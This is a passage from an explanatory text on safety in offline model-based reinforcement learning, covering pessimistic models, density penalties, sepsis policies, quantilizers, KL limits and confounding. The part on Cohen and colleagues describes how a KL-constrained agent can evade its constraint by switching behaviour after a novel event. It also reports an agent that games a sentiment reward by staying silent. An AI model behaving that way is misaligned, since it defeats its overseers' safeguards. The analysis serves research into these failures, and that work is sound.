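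The second inequality includes a term for how much pessimism can lower a policy's estimated return. When a policy reaches an unknown pair, the pessimistic model assigns it a return of −100 from then on, while the real system might have given it +100. The term is this difference of 200, discounted by the number of steps taken to reach the pair. It is about 181 if the policy reaches its first unknown pair at step 10, 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 73 at step 100, only 1.3 at step 500, and zero if the policy never reaches one.

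Together the inequalities limit how much worse the chosen policy can be than any other policy. The first says that the chosen policy really is about as good as the pessimistic model predicts. The planner chose it because it scored best in that model, or within some search error ε of the best. The second then limits how much the pessimistic model can have undervalued the competitor. Setting aside ε and the starting-state error, the shortfall is at most

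[4γR/(1 − γ)²] · α + [2R/(1 − γ)] · E[γᴴ]

where H now belongs to the competitor. If the competitor is the best possible policy, the second term is what the planner may lose by refusing good actions. Kidambi and colleagues also construct a case in which no method that learns only from the records can avoid this kind of loss, so up to a logarithmic factor it isn't a fault of their algorithm. In their example, reward waits at the end of a chain of states, and the records don't show which action leads along the chain, so any learner has to guess.

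If the competitor is the behaviour policy and every pair it visits is known, H is infinite and the second term disappears. The trained policy is then at least as good as past practice, apart from the error terms. This is probably the most useful part of the result for an engineer, although the remaining allowance is still 39.6 when α = 0.001.

### What the theorem assumes

These statements all concern expected reward. If the reward counts output and coolant but not damage to the tank, a policy can satisfy the theorem and still ruin the tank. Including damage in the reward helps but doesn't guarantee safety, because a rare disaster may barely lower the average. Suppose a policy earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 90, but has one chance in a thousand of an immediate disaster worth −100. Its expected value is 0.999 × 90 − 0.001 × 100 = 89.8, so a planner would choose it over a harmless policy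 worth 89.

The theorem also assumes that the model's accuracy on known pairs "can be guaranteed". For a system with a limited number of states and actions, Kidambi and colleagues obtain this guarantee by counting how often the behaviour policy has tried each pair. If it has tried a pair often enough, the recorded frequencies of the next states are very likely to be close to the true probabilities. This method does not work for continuous temperatures and valve positions, because the same pair hardly ever occurs twice.

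The practical version of MOReL uses ensemble disagreement instead, measured as the largest gap between the predictions of any two of its four neural networks f₁, …, f₄:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

The pair counts as unknown if this gap exceeds a threshold the engineer tunes. No formula connects the threshold to α, so the practical algorithm has the structure the theorem describes but not its guarantee.

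The case for rejection rests on experiments. Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with five datasets for each robot and about a million recorded steps per dataset. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 cases. Planning without HALT did about as well as some earlier methods at first, but on three of the robots performance fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, as one would expect from a planner that exploits errors in its model. With HALT, learning stayed stable, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose far above its true value.

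MOReL's returns depended heavily on the quality of the records. For the two-legged robot Walker2d, it reached an average return of 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with data from a random one. The rule kept the planner near what the records could support, so the random policy's data limited it to a low return.

### Penalties based on density

A recent version of the soft penalty replaces model uncertainty with a density model. The method, GORMPO, comes from Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*. At each step of a rollout, the dynamics model predicts a next state ŝ′, and a density model p then estimates how common the combination of that state and the action is in the records. The penalty is λ times

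û(ŝ′, a) = tanh( max( τ − log p(ŝ′, a), 0 ) )

where τ is a threshold. Combinations above the threshold cost nothing. Below it, the tanh function keeps û under 1, which matters because different density models produce scores on wildly different scales. On test data for one robot, the average negative log-likelihood was about −21 for one density model and over 750,000 for another.

The tanh also makes the penalty almost hard. Three units below the threshold, where the density is about 20 times lower than at the threshold, û is already 0.995, so a combination a million times rarer receives practically the same penalty.

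The density covers the next state and the action but not the current state. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't distinguish between starting states that lead to the same combination. Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a tank at 80 °C with the valve 30% open will cool to 70 °C. The combination of 70 °C and 30% falls in the cluster of 200 unusual hours, so the density model may apply no penalty because the prediction error makes the action look familiar.

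GORMPO's theorem resembles the first inequality of MOReL's. It says that a policy's true value is at least its penalised value minus

(γc · ε_model + λ · ε_density + ε_reward) / (1 − γ)

with c = R/(1 − γ) and λ = γcC. Here ε_model is the model error that remains even where records are dense, ε_density is the largest error in the logarithm of the density, and ε_reward is the largest error in the predicted reward. The constant C says how quickly the dynamics model's error may grow as the penalty rises. Take R = 1, γ = 0.99 and C = 1. Then λ is 99, and a density estimate that is within about 1% everywhere still contributes 99 × 0.01/0.01 = 99, again half the range.

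The 1% has to hold for every combination, including those far from any record, where there is no data to check it against. Tumay and colleagues say that this assumption cannot be verified theoretically. The theorem also assumes the intuition behind the support check, which is that the dynamics model is accurate wherever density is high.

The experiments used three D4RL datasets with about a quarter of the records removed to create sparse regions, and added the density penalty to two existing methods. MBPO trains a policy on short rollouts without any penalty, while MOBILE already penalises disagreement among its models. The table gives average scores over three runs, using the best of five density models in each case.

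| Robot | MBPO | MBPO with density penalty | MOBILE | MOBILE with density penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 | 106.0 |
| Hopper | 4.8 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 113.0 |
| Walker2d | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 | 118.0 |

Picking the best of five density models after seeing their scores overstates the method's performance. Adding the wrong density model to MOBILE on Walker2d cut its score from 116.0 to 49.2, with a standard deviation of about 41. The team also chose λ by testing several values in the simulator, which an engineer with only recorded data couldn't do.

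Better detection of unfamiliar data usually, but not always, went with better policies. On Hopper, the density model that best separated real records from artificially shifted ones gave MOBILE almost no improvement (95.5), while a diffusion model that separated them worst raised the score to 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model assigned such low likelihoods that the penalty stayed near its maximum, which kept the policy close to the records. If so, the gain came mainly from general caution rather than accurate detection.

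The method was also tested on records from patients with heart pumps, where the task is to reduce the pump's support without destabilising the patient. The tests used a simulator in place of real patients. No method was best on all three measures: stability, successful reduction of support, and few abrupt changes. Two of the five density models imposed no penalty during training, so the check had no effect in those runs.

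Fang and colleagues combine the hard and soft rules. Their model gives each predicted transition an energy, a learned number that is low for transitions like those in the records. If the energy exceeds a threshold, the rollout ends. Otherwise, the method subtracts a penalty based on how much the ensemble members disagree about future value. The method averaged 80.8 on D4RL, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

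Ending a rollout gives everything after it a value of zero, whereas MOReL would assign the worst possible value. Zero works as a penalty only if ordinary rewards are positive. If a task has only negative rewards, every normal rollout has a negative value, and the planner would favor the rejected pairs. The accompanying bound also doesn't depend on when a rejection happens. If the best policy is certain to meet a rejected pair at step 100, the bound allows a loss of 200, while MOReL's term allows 73.

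### When a perfect model makes the methods fail

All of these designs treat errors in the dynamics model as the problem, so a better model should give better policies. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping everything else the same. With no model error there is no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero and the three methods reduce to the same procedure. One set of runs therefore represents all three.

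The table shows average scores over six runs. RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. "Mixed" data come from a policy at various stages of training, and "medium-expert" data come from both a mediocre policy and an expert one.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
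| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

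In five of the nine cases, the penalty-based method lost more than 80% of its score when given a perfect model. HalfCheetah was much less affected.

The cause lies in how these methods train a policy. They learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Each simulated step from s to s′ updates it:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The new value of s therefore depends on the current estimate for s′. To stop model errors from accumulating, the methods also keep rollouts short, often one or five steps, and start each from a recorded state. Some states can then appear only at the end of a rollout, so training uses their values but never updates them. Sims and colleagues call these states "edge-of-reach".

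Four states in a row, A, B, C and D, are enough to show the effect. In A, B and C, the policy can stay, which earns 0.1, or move one place to the right, which earns nothing. In D, it can only stay, which earns nothing. The best plan is to stay in A forever, which is worth 10. The records contain only state A, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout can reach D on its third step, but it ends before the policy can act there.

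Suppose the untrained network estimates the value of D at 20. The true value is 0, but no update corrects the estimate. The estimated value of moving from C to D is then 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, that of moving from B to C is 19.6, and that of moving from A to B is 19.4. The trained policy goes to D and earns nothing. The dynamics model was right about every transition, so ensemble disagreement is zero and the check rejects nothing. One more step per rollout, or a single record of state B, would have let training correct the value of D.

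If the four values were stored separately in a table, the error would stop at 20. In a neural network, the same parameters produce the values of C and D, so raising C's value tends to raise D's, and the next update then raises C's further. Sims and colleagues saw value estimates pass 10¹⁰ in a task where a single step earns about 4. Exaggerated rewards from a faulty model can't explain this, since they would have to be around 10⁸ per step, and the learned model's rewards almost exactly matched the real ones.

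They tested the explanation directly in a simple two-dimensional world. Training with truncated rollouts failed there as well, even though the dynamics were exact. When they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else, the policy succeeded. These states made up only 0.4% of those used in training.

Correct values aren't available in practice, so RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state:

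Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Where training has updated the values, the value functions roughly agree, so taking their minimum changes little. At edge-of-reach states they differ widely, so the minimum is low, which discourages the policy from going there. Ten value functions were enough for every dataset but one. RAVL kept its performance under the true dynamics, although Sims and colleagues retuned one of its settings for that test. Retuning λ could not help the penalty methods, because uncertainty is zero under the true dynamics and the penalty is therefore zero for any λ.

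If this is right, the earlier penalties succeeded on these benchmarks partly by accident. Model uncertainty and the chance of meeting an edge-of-reach state both tend to be higher far from the recorded data, so penalising uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. The supporting evidence is moderate, with correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions on three datasets.

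Untrained values may also explain the results for GORMPO. MBPO without a penalty scored 64 on HalfCheetah, 5 on Hopper and 3 on Walker2d. Sims and colleagues got 85, 6 and 8 with perfect dynamics and fuller versions of the same datasets. Tumay and colleagues attribute the two low scores to accumulating model error and wrong predictions of when an episode ends, but the comparison doesn't separate this explanation from untrained values. A density penalty would remain even with a perfect model, because it measures how rare a combination is in the records. But it can never exceed λ per step, whereas untrained values can grow without limit.

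Sims and colleagues count MOReL among the methods that fail, but the original MOReL might not have failed in this way. They tested a training procedure with very short rollouts, while Kidambi and colleagues planned with a different algorithm over horizons of 400 or 500 steps. The finding also doesn't contradict MOReL's theorem, because the theorem concerns the full value of a policy and assumes a planner that can find a good policy.

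The finding also does not make model error harmless. Sims and colleagues point out that the learned models for these robots are very accurate over short rollouts, and they describe dynamics error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty. When they applied RAVL to robots controlled from camera images, keeping the old uncertainty penalty improved the results.

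## Unsafe actions that the records contain

A support check does not measure harm, so it accepts harmful actions that people have taken before. This is true even when the score is ensemble disagreement, which measures only how much the models' predictions of what will happen next differ. If a valve setting damages the tank every time, and the log shows this often enough, all the models predict the damage, so the setting gets a low score and the check accepts it more readily than a setting whose effects are unclear.

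If the objective omits a harm, the check does not stop the planner from choosing harmful actions that appear in the records. Some of these actions are mistakes that people made. Others did little total harm because people took them rarely, but an optimiser can repeat them hour after hour. Tampering can also add harmful actions to the records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds explicit safety limits to a support check because clinical data might contain unsafe interventions.

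### Harmful patterns in hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), and adjust both every few hours. Hospitals record these decisions in detail, so researchers often use these records to train treatment policies.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) examined a model that had learned to imitate clinicians' doses in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Ren and Liao set recorded patients' blood lactate to each of 15 values, left all other measurements unchanged, and averaged the recommended treatment. High lactate is a warning sign in septic shock, and guidelines call for more support as it rises. At moderate to high levels, the model recommended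 about 15% less treatment than at the lowest level, with a partial recovery at the extremes. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67.

A second model, which did not see past doses and gave less weight to the most common ones, increased treatment by about 10% as lactate rose. The imitator still scored better on standard measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second model, and its estimated policy value was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

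Ren and Liao blame the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients, which the records do not label. If they are right, a support check would accept the reduced doses, because clinicians gave them to patients with high lactate.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The test raised lactate to five standard deviations above its mean without changing anything else, so some test patients had combinations of values that rarely occur together, and the model may have been extrapolating. The lactate results come from one training run per model. The two models also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

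A system that recommends only what doctors did for similar patients can also give poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that finds the 100 most similar recorded cases, groups them by which of twelve treatments the patients received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Each treatment has only about eight cases on average, so a poor treatment can have the lowest death rate by chance.

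For 6,928 patients whose records the system had not learned from, its recommendations had an estimated value 2.97 points higher on the study's scale than the clinicians' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The difference was −1.43 for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely and −2.98 for patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems. Neither is clearly different from zero, but both are significantly lower than the figures for the remaining patients.

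Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six difficult cases to 228 US critical-care physicians, after five experts had rated every treatment option. Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Always following the system would have produced one in only 31.8%. Physicians who saw its single recommendation reached 56.3%, partly because they often changed poor advice into a similar but better treatment. An automatic planner would have no physician to make those changes. The improvement over unaided physicians wasn't statistically significant, and the study measured expert ratings rather than patient outcomes.

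### How an optimiser multiplies a rare harm

At 80 °C, the tank's operators normally opened the valve to at least 65%. Suppose 80 °C and 65% occur together 5 times in the 10,000 hours, and a pressure alarm followed 3 of those times. The plant keeps its alarms in a separate list, and the planner's objective does not count them.

A policy trained to save coolant now chooses this pair in half of all hours. The support check accepts the pair every time because it is in the log. The pair's frequency rises from 5 to 5,000 per 10,000 hours. If the alarm rate stays at three in five, the expected number of alarms over the same period rises from 3 to 3,000.

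Five records are also too few to show how dangerous the pair is. A 95% confidence interval for the alarm rate runs from about 15% to 95%, or about 700 to 4,700 alarms. An action can be inside the data and still have too few records to judge it by.

One policy learned from hospital records recommends a drug much more often than clinicians gave it, although the increase may be beneficial. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, another vasopressor. They then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients, and the rule would have started it in 87%.

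The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower where the clinicians' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences between patients could have affected this result, despite several checks. Clinicians had also assessed each patient individually, so the comparison doesn't directly test giving the drug to almost nine in ten patients.

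The rule's reward combined mortality, lactate, blood pressure, an organ failure score, and the norepinephrine dose. Any side effect that these measures miss would become about 2.8 times as common, assuming the additional patients are equally susceptible to it.

### Limiting frequency with a density ratio

A limit on this multiplication has to take account of how often a policy uses each pair. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that the recorded process spends at a pair, and d(s, a) the share that the new policy spends there. The density ratio is d(s, a)/μ(s, a). Let h(s, a) be the expected harm from one visit, which is zero or positive. The average harm per step is Σ μh under the old behaviour and Σ dh under the new policy, with both sums taken over all pairs. If the density ratio is at most C everywhere, then

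Σ d h = Σ (d/μ) · μ h ≤ C · Σ μ h

so the new policy causes at most C times as much harm as the old behaviour. With C = 10, the tank's policy could choose the pair of 80 °C and 65% in at most 50 of 10,000 hours, which limits the expected alarms there to 30.

Support alone gives no such limit, because it only requires μ to be above zero wherever d is above zero. If only one pair causes harm and the recorded process spends a share p of its time there, a policy that always chooses that pair multiplies the harm by 1/p. This factor is 2,000 for the pair in the tank, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

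The inequality holds for any harm h, including one that nobody has measured or put into the objective. But it assumes that a visit does as much harm under the new policy as it did before. If pressure builds over consecutive hours at 65%, 50 hours in a row could cause more than 30 alarms.

The limit on the density ratio also restricts good actions. With C = 10, a policy can spend all its time on a group of state-action pairs only if that group makes up at least a tenth of the recorded time. If the operators had found an excellent setting but used it for only five hours, the policy could use it for at most fifty hours in a period as long as the records.

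### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented at a workshop in 2016, builds this kind of limit into how an agent chooses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, described the method in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to γ.

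With q = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was under γ, and the rest are never chosen. The density ratio is therefore at most 1/q. The inequality above then limits the expected cost to 10 times that of following γ for a 0.1-quantilizer, and to 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this cost guarantee. The guarantee limits each action's probability to at most γ(a)/q, so an agent does best by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to one.

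MIRI stresses that the result depends heavily on γ. If people cause a disaster once in a hundred years of operation, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause one every ten years. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason to expect this is that the increases in probability allowed at each step multiply. An agent that may double the probability of an action at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. The density ratio in the tank example avoids this problem because it applies to the share of time spent at each pair, but that share is harder to calculate.

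A sepsis system uses a similar limit. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The system draws N candidates from this model, and a separate model ranks them by estimated long-term outcome. The system can select a treatment only if it is among the N candidates, so the probability of selecting it is at most N times its probability under the language model.

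On records of patients excluded from training, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). However, Pei and colleagues caution that their method doesn't guarantee that the records cover every treatment it selects. The limit is set relative to a model of the clinicians, and that model may give some probability to treatments clinicians would never choose.

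### Staying close to a learned base policy

A common way to keep a policy near a base policy is to limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio between the new policy π and the base policy β, measured in nats. If no ratio exceeds C, the divergence is at most ln C, which is 2.3 nats for C = 10. But a divergence below ln C does not guarantee that every ratio is below C. A policy within 2.3 nats of its base can choose an action a tenth of the time even if the base policy chooses it only once in a billion times.

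*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. Its first result is that being close to the imitation doesn't ensure being close to the people. Suppose the tank's operators never close the valve at 80 °C, but a model of the operators gives this action a probability of 0.001 because its data cannot rule it out. The operators' divergence from the model is only about 0.001 nats, so the model looks nearly perfect. But a policy identical to the model, with zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the operators because it sometimes closes the valve at 80 °C.

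Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the trusted behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the trusted people's actions so far.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on chooses actions that nearly maximise the agent's objective.
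3. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The records can't reduce this proportion, because both programs predicted them equally well.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent that makes the switch pays at most about Δ bits of KL divergence, and pays it only once.

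If Δ is 1,000 bits, the total penalty is about 693 nats, however long the agent then continues. Over 10,000 decisions, that averages about 0.07 nats per decision. More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, which raises Δ, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

Another experiment tested the idea with a real language model, Mixtral, as the base policy. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the replies of a student, also played by Mixtral, had positive sentiment. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only some of the time.

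In both cases, much of the divergence came in the first few responses, and staying silent after that added little. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can adopt a behaviour that the base model would produce once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The agent was therefore probably further from human behaviour than one would infer from its budget.

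This supports part of the theory, but the idealised imitator cannot run on any computer, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also say the experiment didn't verify one step of their argument, which is that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. Still, the basic problem also applies to a density-ratio limit in a plant. If a learned density model overstates how common a pair is in the records, the policy can use that pair more often than the limit is meant to allow.

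Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the trusted people, gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks for human help with the remaining probability. If the true behaviour is among the plausible models, a policy close to this imitator is also close to the people's behaviour and never does anything they would never do. Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test, and even a perfect one would allow harmful actions that the trusted people sometimes take.

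### When the records contain only safe behaviour

Staying inside the data can work very well if the data is good. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negative. They trained about 16,000 policies using five algorithms, on simulated walking and running robots from the D4RL benchmark and robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

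Some records of the robots Hopper and Walker2d had a strong "length bias", meaning that longer recordings also had higher scores. With these records, two of the algorithms, both provably pessimistic, generally learned good policies from the wrong rewards. In a few cases these policies outperformed ones trained with the true reward. They also kept the robots upright for longer.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the recordings stopping when a robot falls, which leaves no data on the states that follow. A pessimistic algorithm treats states without data as bad and learns to stay inside the data for as long as possible. For these robots, staying inside the data means not falling, and the recordings in which they stay up longest are also the ones in which they perform best. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that several methods have it, including MOReL and MOPO.

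The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, and in most cases policies trained there with wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour. On mixed data for Hopper and Walker2d, which allowed many ways of staying inside the records, wrong rewards generally gave worse policies than the true reward did. More varied data can therefore make a policy worse if the reward is wrong, because more bad behaviour falls within the records. The algorithm also mattered. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d.

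The robot-arm recordings were biased toward success in a different way, because failed attempts ended at a time limit while successful ones were treated as continuing indefinitely. Across 15 tasks, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally succeeded at least as often as simple imitation, even when trained with wrong rewards.

The safety guarantee mainly requires that the data cover only safe states and that at least one safe policy can stay inside the data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough records then visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. The proof also assumes that the density ratio of the best policy to the data is finite, but it sets no upper limit, so even a ratio of 1,000 would be allowed. The safety therefore comes from the data and not from a limit on how often the policy repeats what the data contain.

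Engineers can remove unsafe records before training, so the people who produced the records need not have acted safely. Li and colleagues tried this on SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that labels unsafe events with a cost. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained the two pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The policies performed about as well as the best specialised safety method for each task, and their costs were generally low except in tasks that involve moving in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

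Deleting only the records with bad outcomes is riskier when the same action can turn out well or badly. If the plant deleted the three hourly records in the tank's log that led to alarms, two records of 80 °C and 65% without an alarm would remain. The support check would still accept that combination, and a model trained on the remaining records would predict that it is harmless. For the check to reject it, the plant would have to remove all five records, including the two in which nothing went wrong.

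## Unrecorded causes and systems that have changed

Using a support check assumes that actions similar to those in the log will have similar results. This assumption can fail if an unrecorded factor influenced both the operators' choices and the results, or if the plant has changed since the log ended. In either case, the dynamics model can predict the wrong outcome even for an action with plenty of data.

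### Choosing an action and imposing it

The tank's log has a cluster of 200 hours at 70 °C with the valve 30% open. Suppose the explanation is a second cooling pump that the log doesn't record, and that operators usually cut the valve to 30% because this pump was running. It was running in 190 of the hours, and the temperature fell by 2 °C. In the other 10 it was off, and the temperature rose by 15 °C. (The plant shut down after each of these ten hours, so 85 °C appears in the data only as an outcome, never as a temperature at which operators chose a setting.) A model that predicts the average outcome gives

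(190 × (−2) + 10 × 15) / 200 = −1.15 °C.

Statisticians call a variable like the pump an unobserved confounder. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, defines it as unrecorded information about the state that affects both the recorded choices and the next state. Most methods for judging a policy from records assume no such variables exist. Kallus and Zhou point out that unobserved confounders are generally present in fields like healthcare, where researchers depend on records because experiments are too costly or unethical.

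*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) splits the state into an observed part and an unobserved part. The behaviour policy depends on both, but the new policy can depend only on the observed part. Let s be the observed part, u the unobserved part, and Y the outcome, which here is the temperature change over the next hour. When operators chose action a, the average outcome was

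E[Y | s, a] = Σᵤ P(u | s, a) · E[Y | s, a, u]

If a planner imposes a regardless of u, the average outcome is

E[Y | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ P(u | s) · E[Y | s, a, u]

where "do" marks an imposed action. The tank's physics is the same in both formulas, and only the weights differ. The first uses the pump's states in the hours when operators chose 30%, so it gives 95% of the weight to "running". The second uses the pump's states in all hours at 70 °C. If the pump runs in only 20% of those hours, imposing the action gives

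0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 15 = +11.6 °C.

A planner that predicts slight cooling would therefore heat the tank to 85 °C four times out of five. A nearest-neighbour check accepts the action because the log contains 200 examples of it. Ensemble disagreement is also low, since every model learns roughly the same average from the same outcomes.

More records of the same kind do not help. With 200 records, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −1.7 to −0.6 °C. With 20,000, the interval would be a tenth as wide and still centred on −1.15 °C. An engineer looking at the individual outcomes would see the ten large rises and probably ask about them. A model that predicts a full distribution would also include them, but it would assign them a probability of 5%, when their probability under the planner is 80%.

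If the plant recorded whether the pump was on, the model could learn that 30% is harmful when the pump is off. But Wang and colleagues caution that a model's internal state can omit a variable even when it is recorded.

Experiments are another remedy. If a coin toss sets the valve, the pump cannot influence the setting. A simulator allows an even cleaner comparison because it can return to exactly the same state, including hidden variables, and try another action. *OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated robots. Adding the alternative actions to successful demonstrations cut the error in predicted images by 34.5%. The model also identified the right outcome among 16 in 71.3% of cases, up from 21.1%. The experiment did not examine hidden causes, so the gain probably came from the wider range of actions. In a real plant, the tank can't be returned to an earlier state,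 and it would overheat if a coin toss set the valve to 30% with the pump off.

### Four sources of bias

King and Zeng, whose distance bound supplies the argument for support scores, also worked out which errors such scores do not address. They start with the simplest estimate of an action's effect, which is the average outcome in cases with the action minus the average in cases without it. Let D be 1 for cases with the action and 0 for the others, and let Y₀ be the outcome that a case would have had without the action. As an estimate of the effect on the cases with the action, this difference has a bias of

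E(Y₀ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 0) = Δₒ + Δₚ + Δᵢ + Δₑ

The left-hand side is how much the two groups would have differed even if nobody had taken the action, and the right-hand side splits that difference by source.

| Component | How it arises | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable bias, Δₒ | The analysis leaves out a common cause of the action and the outcome | The unrecorded pump |
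| Post-treatment bias, Δₚ | The analysis holds constant something that the action changes | Holding constant the temperature of the coolant leaving the tank after the valve moves |
| Interpolation bias, Δᵢ | The analysis adjusts wrongly for known variables where the two groups overlap | Fitting a straight line to a curved response |
| Extrapolation bias, Δₑ | The analysis needs comparisons in a region where one group has no cases | Predicting the result of 30% at 80 °C |

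A support check addresses only extrapolation bias. At 70 °C and 30%, the model doesn't have to extrapolate, and the whole 12.75 °C gap between −1.15 °C and 11.6 °C comes from the omitted pump.

Interpolation bias is usually the easiest to find, because ordinary tests of a model's fit work where there is data. Omitted variable bias and post-treatment bias are harder to find, and fixing one can make the other worse. For example, a country's income may affect whether it becomes a democracy, and democracy may also affect income. Holding income constant then removes part of democracy's effect, but ignoring income may leave out a common cause. Doing the analysis both ways doesn't solve this, because the true effect can be larger or smaller than both estimates.

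King and Zeng suggest asking about the combined effect of the two variables, such as becoming a democracy and growing richer at the same time. A similar approach would work in the tank if the plant recorded whether the pump was running and the planner controlled it. The planner could then treat "valve at 30%, pump running" as a single action, for which the correct prediction is −2 °C.

King and Zeng acknowledge that the results of their hull and distance tests depend on which variables the analyst includes and how well they are measured. Even if a question passes both tests, the answer can be invalid for other reasons.

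### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

When nobody can record the hidden variable, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how much influence it would need to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) apply this method to sequences of decisions in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. They assume that the hidden variable can change the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, it has no influence on the choice. If Γ is 2, the odds that operators choose 30% over 50% can be at most twice as high with the pump running as with it off.

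For a single decision, the simplest bound follows in four steps:

1. Suppose u were known. Giving each record of action a the weight P(a | s) / P(a | s, u) would turn the average outcome under the operators into the average outcome when a planner imposes a. Records with the pump running would count for less, because operators chose 30% unusually often in those hours.
2. The limit on the odds means that P(a | s, u) can vary by at most a factor of Γ between values of u. P(a | s) is an average of these probabilities, so every weight lies between 1/Γ and Γ.
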